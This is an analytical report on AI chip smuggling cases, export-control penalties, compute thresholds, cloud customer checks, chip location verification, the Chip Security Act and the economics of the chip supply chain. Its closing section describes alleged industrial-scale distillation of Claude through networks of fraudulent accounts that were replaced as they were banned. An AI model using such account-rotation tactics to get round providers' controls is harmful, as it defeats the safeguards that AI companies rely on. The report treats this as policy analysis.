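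Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its own policies and that it was cooperating with investigators (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know about the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

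The case also shows how late an end-use check can come. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment dates the deception of the inspector to December 2025, about seven months after the $510 million of shipments. The servers were out of reach by then, but the check was still useful because the attempt to get around it led to some of the charges and cameras recorded the preparations.

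### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites covered the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are. They could be in China, or at sites that Nvidia's records did not include.

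Kondi found that Megaspeed had a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If its ultimate parent were headquartered in China, Megaspeed would have needed a licence for advanced chips under the October 2023 rule, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, shortly after the Justice and Commerce departments announced that they were investigating Megaspeed for possible crimes. As of late November, prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed.

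BIS said it blacklisted Megaspeed and other companies because it saw a significant risk that they were helping to divert advanced chips or would do so in future, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This is a judgement about risk, not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba, which owns one of the other listed companies, called the listing "erroneous" and said its unit had never diverted restricted chips. Singapore is separately examining whether Megaspeed broke local law.

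The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's last sales, so it may have little effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips. Chris McGuire argued that it would have almost none, because BIS left out a designation ("Footnote 4") that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that the omission matters only for less powerful chips, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide. Megaspeed therefore needs a licence for advanced chips in any case, and BIS will now presume denial. This reading fits the text of the rules better. The listing also matters beyond chip sales, because Malaysia has promised to tell its data centres not to serve blacklisted companies.

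### Profits and penalties

Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight. Resale prices in China may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, a smuggler makes $125,000 per server before paying brokers, shippers and front companies. Nvidia argues that diverted servers are of limited use because they get no support or software updates, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, but buyers seem willing to pay the higher resale prices anyway.

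If the only penalty is seizure, a smuggler who is caught loses $250,000. A successful sale earns $125,000, so smuggling is profitable on average as long as the probability of losing the server is below 125/(125 + 250), or one in three. American export law also allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. A smuggler who loses the server and pays the full fine loses $750,000, so smuggling is profitable only if the probability is below one in seven. If the server resells for twice its original price, the limits rise to one in two and one in four.

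Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which is in the middle of these figures. But that quarter includes cases that only journalists have reported and cases in which the chips had already reached China. The chance that a smuggler actually takes a loss must be lower, so smuggling is probably still profitable on average, at least for people whom American courts can't reach.

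Fines are even less effective against front companies, which may have few assets. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving $160 million of Nvidia chips, and prosecutors called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. His company had "virtually no assets", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), and more than $50 million came from sources tied to China. Seizing chips worked better, and the authorities say they kept about $100 million worth from leaving the country.

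Prison is a more serious threat to individuals. Conspiring to violate export controls carries a sentence of up to 20 years, but a broker can largely ignore that if he is in a country that will not extradite him.

A large manufacturer has more to lose. If it earns 10% on a $250,000 server, its profit is $25,000 and the maximum fine is $500,000, so knowingly selling to smugglers is profitable only if the chance of the fine is below about 5%. Its share price can also fall. Supermicro's shares fell by a third the day after the indictment, although the company was not charged. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that tight legal caps on civil fines give exporters little reason to check their customers properly. The caps seem high enough to give exporters that reason if BIS often imposes fines near the maximum, but a company that asks few questions may reasonably expect BIS not to.

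Total penalties are small compared with the trade. If the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 cost as much each as those in the Supermicro case, they were worth about $8.5 billion. Penalties for all export violations that year totaled $324 million, less than 4% of that amount. Some penalties for the 2025 shipments will come later, but the delay weakens deterrence. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, nearly four years after the alleged scheme began, and by then buyers in China will have used the chips for years.

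Congress could raise the penalties or make them more likely. Pending bills could increase fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, has asked lawmakers to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Higher fines would mostly affect companies with assets in the United States. More agents and inspectors would probably be more effective against front companies, provided they look for chips before shipment. But they may have an incentive to focus on established companies, which pay the largest fines, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended the budget request by telling Congress that agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines.

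## Training thresholds, customer checks and verification on the chip

Inspectors often find smuggled chips only after buyers in China have started using them. Governments can also regulate how people use chips, wherever they are. They can impose legal obligations on anyone who trains a very large model, or require cloud companies to identify their customers and exporters to track chips after a sale. Some of these rules are already law, while others depend on technology that no chip maker sells yet.

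### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Before training starts, developers can estimate a model's total with the usual formula of six operations per weight per token. About two of the six (a multiplication and an addition) make the prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weight.

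Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but well below the 10²⁶ in California's and New York's laws. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in nearly five months.

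For models that use only part of their network at a time, the formula should count only the weights used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all its weights would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put it above the threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
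|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
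| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

A model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. None of these laws forbids training above its threshold.

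The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Kasanmascheff, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, on 19 November 2026. The bill would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

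### Why a fixed threshold becomes less accurate

Training methods keep improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about 27 months. The paper's range for the halving time is wide, implying anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Hardware is also getting cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt some of them from the duties, but it would also exclude a larger number of capable models.

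Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can reduce the computing needed much faster. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a 32-billion-weight model made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The small model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. Alibaba had trained its model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took up to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if each of DeepSeek's examples was 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have added only about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. The total was far below every threshold in the table.

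The EU counts the compute that a developer uses to generate training data, but in this example that would add less than 10²¹ operations. New York's legislature addressed distillation more directly in a bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That threshold would probably have excluded a project as cheap as DeepSeek's.

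A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer after training. A model with 100 billion weights does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10¹⁶. The longer reasoning can greatly improve the answer to a hard problem, but none of this computation counts as training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes this point, and Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues more generally that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold.

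Defenders mostly accept these criticisms but see the threshold as a filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, then use tests of those models to decide what their developers must do. Compute is useful because a developer knows it before training, when there is no model to test. A high threshold also spares small companies and universities. Regulators can also update the number. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

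This is a good argument for using thresholds to find the few companies that build the largest models. It doesn't show that models below the threshold are safe, and distillation will probably make more of them powerful. Regulators would need another way to find those powerful models, such as the EU's power to designate a model directly.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Several American proposals would place similar "know your customer" duties on companies that rent out computing power. These checks could reveal both large training runs and heavy use of a finished model, which training thresholds do not cover.

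The Commerce Department proposed detailed customer checks in January 2024, building on an order President Trump had signed three years earlier. American cloud companies would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and IP addresses. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would also have to report the training run to the department, including the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the type of chip.

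The proposal was not in force in July 2026, when Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security called for providers to verify who uses their infrastructure and report it to federal authorities. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes her example of Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud. The case became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Amazon may have known who its customer was, but it had no general duty to tell the government.

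The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in the Senate in November 2026, would give BIS a clearer basis for such checks. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that the bill would also cover data centres inside the United States. Providers would have to check customers only once BIS wrote rules under the bill. They would then have to verify that each customer was unrestricted or had a licence, and BIS could seek civil or criminal penalties against providers that did not.

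BIS may already have some of this power. Tan argues that it could always have set conditions on remote use when licensing chip exports, but had few tools for data centres inside the United States. The House Select Committee on the CCP thought BIS could regulate American cloud providers by restricting what US persons may do, and that the bill would make this simpler. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia has urged Congress to provide a statutory basis for the November 2026 rule, which already requires some customer checks abroad.

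Checks on every customer would be expensive, and Tan expects most of the work to fall on cloud companies because BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware. A rule that depended on what the customer was doing would be even harder to apply, since the provider would have to distinguish a training run from video streaming or office software. Providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability. Tan suggests strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audits for any customer that rents more than a set amount of compute, which would leave most customers unaffected.

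The set amount would need to be fairly low. Tan says the roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used in Indonesia were orders of magnitude fewer than it would need to train a new frontier model. That may be true of the largest models, but if the chips were B200s running at 40% of peak speed, they could do 10²⁵ operations in about four weeks, enough to cross the EU threshold.

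Tan also points out that American intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreigners from US cloud providers, and a ban would end this for Chinese customers. With customer checks, Chinese customers could keep using US cloud services while the government learned more about them, though strict checks might still drive them away.

### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification uses a signal's travel time to show whether a server is still in the building where its owner installed it, which a customer check cannot do. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, explains the method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip. The chip's reply includes cryptographic proof of its identity, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

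Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance = delay × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor and there is a landmark in Singapore. If the chip's reply reaches the landmark after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. A very cautious regulator could instead use the speed of light in empty space, about 300,000 kilometres a second, which nothing can exceed. The limit would then be 450 kilometres, and the conclusion would be the same.

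A slow reply says much less about where the chip is. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, or it could be in Johor on a congested network. The time the chip takes to produce its proof of identity also matters. If that takes 5 milliseconds and the regulator does not subtract it, the 3-millisecond exchange becomes 8 and the limit rises from 300 to 800 kilometres. That is still enough to rule out China when the landmark is in Johor, but not when it is in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border and would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds.

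The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding a missing one, but it could still replace many visits by inspectors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, but regular location readings would have exposed the gap of about 50,000 in its records much earlier.

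### Nvidia's tracking software

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and Nvidia now has a product that does something similar. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service for managing large numbers of chips, and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the customer's server sends data to Nvidia's cloud. TechRound, citing Reuters, describes timing checks between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers.

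Nvidia first required the software from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the software from all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a start date or say exactly how it would verify locations in audits.

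Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone, so the new requirement could greatly expand coverage. Nobody has published evidence that the software has reduced smuggling. The software also doesn't show whose model is running on a chip. For rented computing power, that matters more than where the chip is.

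### Attestation, metering and renewable licences

Location verification depends on attestation, a way for a chip to prove what it is and which low-level software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. During a check, the chip measures its own software and signs the result with the key, and a server compares the result with the values the manufacturer expects. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on request, but only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor older chips such as the H100 and H200 but not attest them, although the H100 has the necessary cryptographic feature.

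Usage metering would record how much work a chip has done. Fleet Intelligence already collects data on utilisation, power and memory bandwidth so that owners can find faults and idle machines. A regulator would need much stronger evidence, because training and inference can both produce high utilisation. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors could then compare the fingerprints with the developer's account of its training.

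A renewable licence would stop or slow a chip whose owner did not have a current permit. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes a version in which each licence covers a limited amount of computing. An H100 running at peak speed does about 5 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. If one licence covered that amount, a developer would need about 19,000 licences to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the issuer could learn of the training run in advance.

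Companies already sell software that needs a valid licence to work fully. Nvidia's programs for sharing one chip among several virtual machines, for example, run more slowly without one. But Nvidia says its AI chips have no kill switch, and a mandatory licence on the chip itself would amount to one.

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation | In Nvidia products |
| Location checks by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia uses related timing checks in Fleet Intelligence |
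| Usage data for the chip's owner | In Nvidia products |
| Metering that would prove to a regulator how much training took place | Proposal |
| Licences that must be renewed for an AI chip to keep working | Proposal; common for software |

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a matching bill in the House. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also called for the government to explore location verification.

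The bill has become less demanding. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required, within a year of enactment, that every covered chip have a mechanism for verifying its location before it was exported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown and recognised existing business practices as security mechanisms. The Commerce Secretary could also waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

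Supporters did not always describe the bill that way. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar said it would implement location verification. The Congressional Budget Office's reading is closer to ZDNet Korea's. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations (signed statements) and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so the committee's text left the choice largely to BIS.

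CBO expected BIS to need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, which is small beside the agency's $235 million annual budget. CBO did not estimate what chip makers would spend on the mechanisms, because it does not treat new conditions on an export licence as a mandate on private companies.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, begins with an assessment, in consultation with the public and other departments, of which mechanisms would reliably verify chips' locations. The bill then went into the Senate's version of the defence bill. The White House had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

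The Chip Security Act, one of the three measures that Senator Scott agreed on 3 December to include in the final defence bill, was still not law on 4 December. Eastland reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department's choice would matter a great deal, because regular stock reports would be easy to introduce but depend on the honesty of the company that files them.

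### Security, privacy and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible, at least for recent chips in data centres with a good connection. But it does not show that the checks work well enough for a legal requirement, which would have to cover far more customers and specify what happens when a reading is missing or unclear.

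Nvidia's strongest objection is to remote control. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch or back door would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government access to users' communications and was found by researchers to have security flaws. This is a serious argument against renewable licences, because a fault or a stolen signing key could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. The argument is much weaker against a system that only reads information. Nvidia describes its Fleet Intelligence program as read-only and has published the code so that customers can check what it collects.

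Reading data from chips can still intrude on privacy. A competitor could learn a lot about a company's plans from the location, number and use of its chips, and a foreign government may not want an American supplier to hold such data about its national laboratories. A narrower system could report only whether a chip is within a permitted area. Owners could then keep their usage data private, and the government enforcing the controls would still learn whether the chip had left the country.

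Trust has been the biggest problem in China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced plans to resume selling the H20 there, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The agency pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and to claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the agency published no evidence of any. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Beijing also wanted to promote domestic chips, so its security concerns may have been partly a pretext, but the American bill made them easier to justify.

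Customers elsewhere could also lose trust. The Townhall column, by a former congressman, compares the bill to a 1998 law that put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He worries that buyers of AI chips will likewise avoid American products. That would be harder for now, because China is the main alternative supplier and, as Tan notes, has very few AI chips to export, but the risk will grow if China produces more of them.

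Tracking could also make exports easier. The findings in the original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) suggest that security mechanisms could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about "vilifying an entire region" but would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. BIS has not yet offered faster licences in return for tracking.

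## Who earns the value that advanced chips create

Nvidia's sales, a common measure of what is at stake in export controls, show only what the seller receives. The buyers of a new technology, the firms that copy it and the owners of the equipment needed to use it often gain much more. How the value is split affects what a government can gain by controlling chips and what it gives up by blocking a sale.

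### Why innovators keep only part of the value

In the early 1970s the British company EMI introduced the first CT scanner, a major advance in radiology. Eight years after entering the American market, EMI had left the business. Teece, an economist, explains why in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not easily provide, and competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric already sold and serviced medical equipment, so it soon overtook EMI with its own scanner.

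To sell an invention, a firm needs things such as factories, distribution and servicing, which Teece calls "complementary assets". If the invention is easy to copy and one firm controls a complementary asset that others can't quickly build, that firm can take most of the profit. Teece calls such an asset a bottleneck. He meant the argument to apply to countries too, since a country can lead in research while the profits go abroad.

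Inventors of technologies with many uses have an even harder time earning the value they create. *General Purpose Technologies* (Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995) studies technologies that many industries use, that keep improving and that help those industries invent things of their own. It gives two reasons why firms invest too little in them. The inventor can't charge for all the benefits, and buyers in each industry ignore that their purchases also pay for improvements that help other industries. Video gamers, for example, paid for years of progress in graphics chips before AI developers bought many of them.

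*Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) gives the example of Pilkington, the British company that introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75%. Pilkington had strong patents but could not build factories all over the world, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenue. If a sheet of glass cost $100 to make by the old process and $25 by the new one, and competition brought its price down to $30, Pilkington would receive $1.80 of the $75 saving.

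Patents protect enabling technologies less well than narrower inventions. Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Profiting from enabling technologies?* that an inventor has to foresee a technology's uses to cover them in the patent, and then watch for infringement in every industry that uses it. Few companies own the complementary assets for even one of those industries. Echelon, a Silicon Valley company, developed a networking standard that tens of millions of devices use, but sold itself in 2018 for only $45 million.

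William Nordhaus estimated the innovator's share for the American economy as a whole in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). If innovators kept the gains from a better method, profits would rise when productivity rose. If competition passed the gains on, prices would fall instead. Nordhaus used data for 1948 to 2001 to measure how much of the gain stayed in profits. He put the innovators' initial share at about 7% and judged that it shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up, while society kept the benefit. For a benefit that lasts indefinitely, the innovators' share of the total present value is roughly

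7% × r ÷ (r + 20%)

where r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 9%, the result is 2.2%, which is also Nordhaus's figure. It is an average over the whole economy and includes many small improvements that were easy to copy. A company that controls a bottleneck can do far better, at least for a time.

### Where the profit goes now

Nvidia is in that position. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the company's net income at $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%.

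The companies before and after Nvidia in the chain are also very profitable, but none earns as much. The table gives their results for 2025, the last full year. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after production, research and administration costs.

| Company | Role | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography machines | €33 billion | about 35% |
| TSMC | Foundry | $122 billion | about 51% |
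| SK Hynix | Memory | 97 trillion won (about $68 billion) | about 49% |
| Nvidia (year to January 2026) | Chip design | $216 billion | about 60% |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | $129 billion | about 35% |

Only part of the other companies' revenue came from AI, so the table overstates what they earned from it. Nvidia has also grown faster than TSMC since then. TrendForce put TSMC's revenue from all its customers in the second quarter of 2026 at about $38.8 billion, 40% of Nvidia's in the quarter that ended in July.

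ASML's revenue is surprisingly low for the only company that makes EUV machines. As a rough calculation, a machine that performs 100 wafer exposures an hour for 7,000 hours a year can process 35,000 wafers if each needs 20 exposures. If each wafer yields 50 chips the size of an H100, that is 1.75 million chips a year, which would sell for more than $50 billion at $30,000 each. ASML charges a one-time price of roughly $200 million for the machine. It could never claim the whole $50 billion, because a chip factory also needs many other machines and much expertise. ASML also has only a handful of customers for EUV machines, and three of them helped pay to develop the technology.

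AI developers are further down the chain. OpenAI spent much more than it earned in 2025, largely on computing power, so its investors in effect paid part of Nvidia's profit. Those investors expect AI developers to earn large profits later. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock market listing. Users also gain, though their gains do not appear in any company's accounts. If a translator pays $20 a month for a chatbot that saves her $100 worth of time, she keeps four-fifths of the value.

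Memory seems to be becoming a second bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and reserve capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and that Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter. On its forecast revenue of $130 billion, that fall would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion, and memory makers would probably receive a good part of that.

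### Why Nvidia's position may not last

Teece notes that bottlenecks can move as a technology develops. Nvidia's largest customers have a strong reason to move this one by designing their own chips. At a gross margin of 74.8%, a chip that Nvidia sells for $30,000 costs it about $7,600 to supply. If a cloud company spent $1 billion designing an equally good chip at the same manufacturing cost, it would recover the money after replacing about 45,000 Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon, which both design their own chips, need far more than that.

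A chip that a customer designs for itself can also suit its work better. Gambardella and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a technology that suits many markets suits each one less well. Nvidia has to sell chips that run almost any model, while Google can design chips for the models it runs and leave out what they don't use. But most other buyers want the flexibility of Nvidia's chips, and their programmers already know its CUDA platform, a complementary asset.

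Nvidia's largest customers, the hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in the October quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. Sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion. The slower growth in sales to hyperscalers is consistent with their replacing some Nvidia chips with their own, although smaller cloud companies also started from a lower base. Sales to both groups still grew very quickly, so custom chips have so far limited Nvidia's market share more than its revenue.

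A company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's margin, but it still pays the margins of TSMC and the memory makers. If many companies do this, more of the profit will probably go to the suppliers they all share. Those suppliers are expanding, however, and new factories tend to push prices down once supply catches up with demand. That would be difficult for Nvidia, whose commitments equal about 13 quarters of its current production costs. If demand fell, it would still have to pay for much of the memory it had ordered.

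Governments can also shift profits from one firm to another. Teece observed that a foreign government can close its market to an innovator and force it to license its technology to local firms. Beijing has reserved some demand for Huawei by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200, though it has not forced Nvidia to license its designs. American controls have the same effect when they keep chips out of China.

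### How value leaves the country that controls the chips

A government that controls chips can restrict who has them more easily than who benefits from them. Renting is a simple example. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40% of the chip's peak speed for sixteen-bit numbers. At $2 an hour, the owner of the chips earns about $140 million. The renter keeps the finished model and can sell access to it for years without owing the chip owner anything more.

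A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of the chance to charge for it, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Companies that host the model then compete mainly on the price of computing. Most of the benefit therefore goes to users, and some of the profit goes to cloud companies and chip makers. American developers have lost value this way. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, for intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

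American users also benefit from training that Chinese companies paid for. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers open-weight models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue probably understates the value of their models to users, because some of these firms give their best models away and earn money indirectly through cloud services and advertising.

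Published research is even harder to charge for. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI based its GPT models on it. Teece's example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect was also an algorithm, the simplex method for solving planning problems. Companies now publish less about their best models, but ideas still spread when employees change jobs, and a competitor can learn a lot just from hearing that a method works.

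### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer use a stronger model to train a weaker one without having the stronger model's weights. CNAS describes four ways to do it. A developer can have the stronger model write training examples, get it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove errors from a dataset, or have it grade the weaker model's answers during training. All four are common and often legal. OpenAI sells tools for distilling its own models, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation to build Olmo 3. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction without the provider's permission, on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its control.

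Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used networks of fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges in total with its Claude models. One network had over 20,000 accounts running at once, and its organisers replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting a model's reasoning but did not name those responsible. OpenAI has made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

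The White House supported these claims in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, accusing entities mainly based in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. The Chinese government denies the allegations.

In November 2026 Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to International Business Times, Reuters found that distillation from American models had spread from universities to commercial developers, some of whom were writing software to automate it. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but it does not show that every developer broke a provider's rules or how much the models improved.

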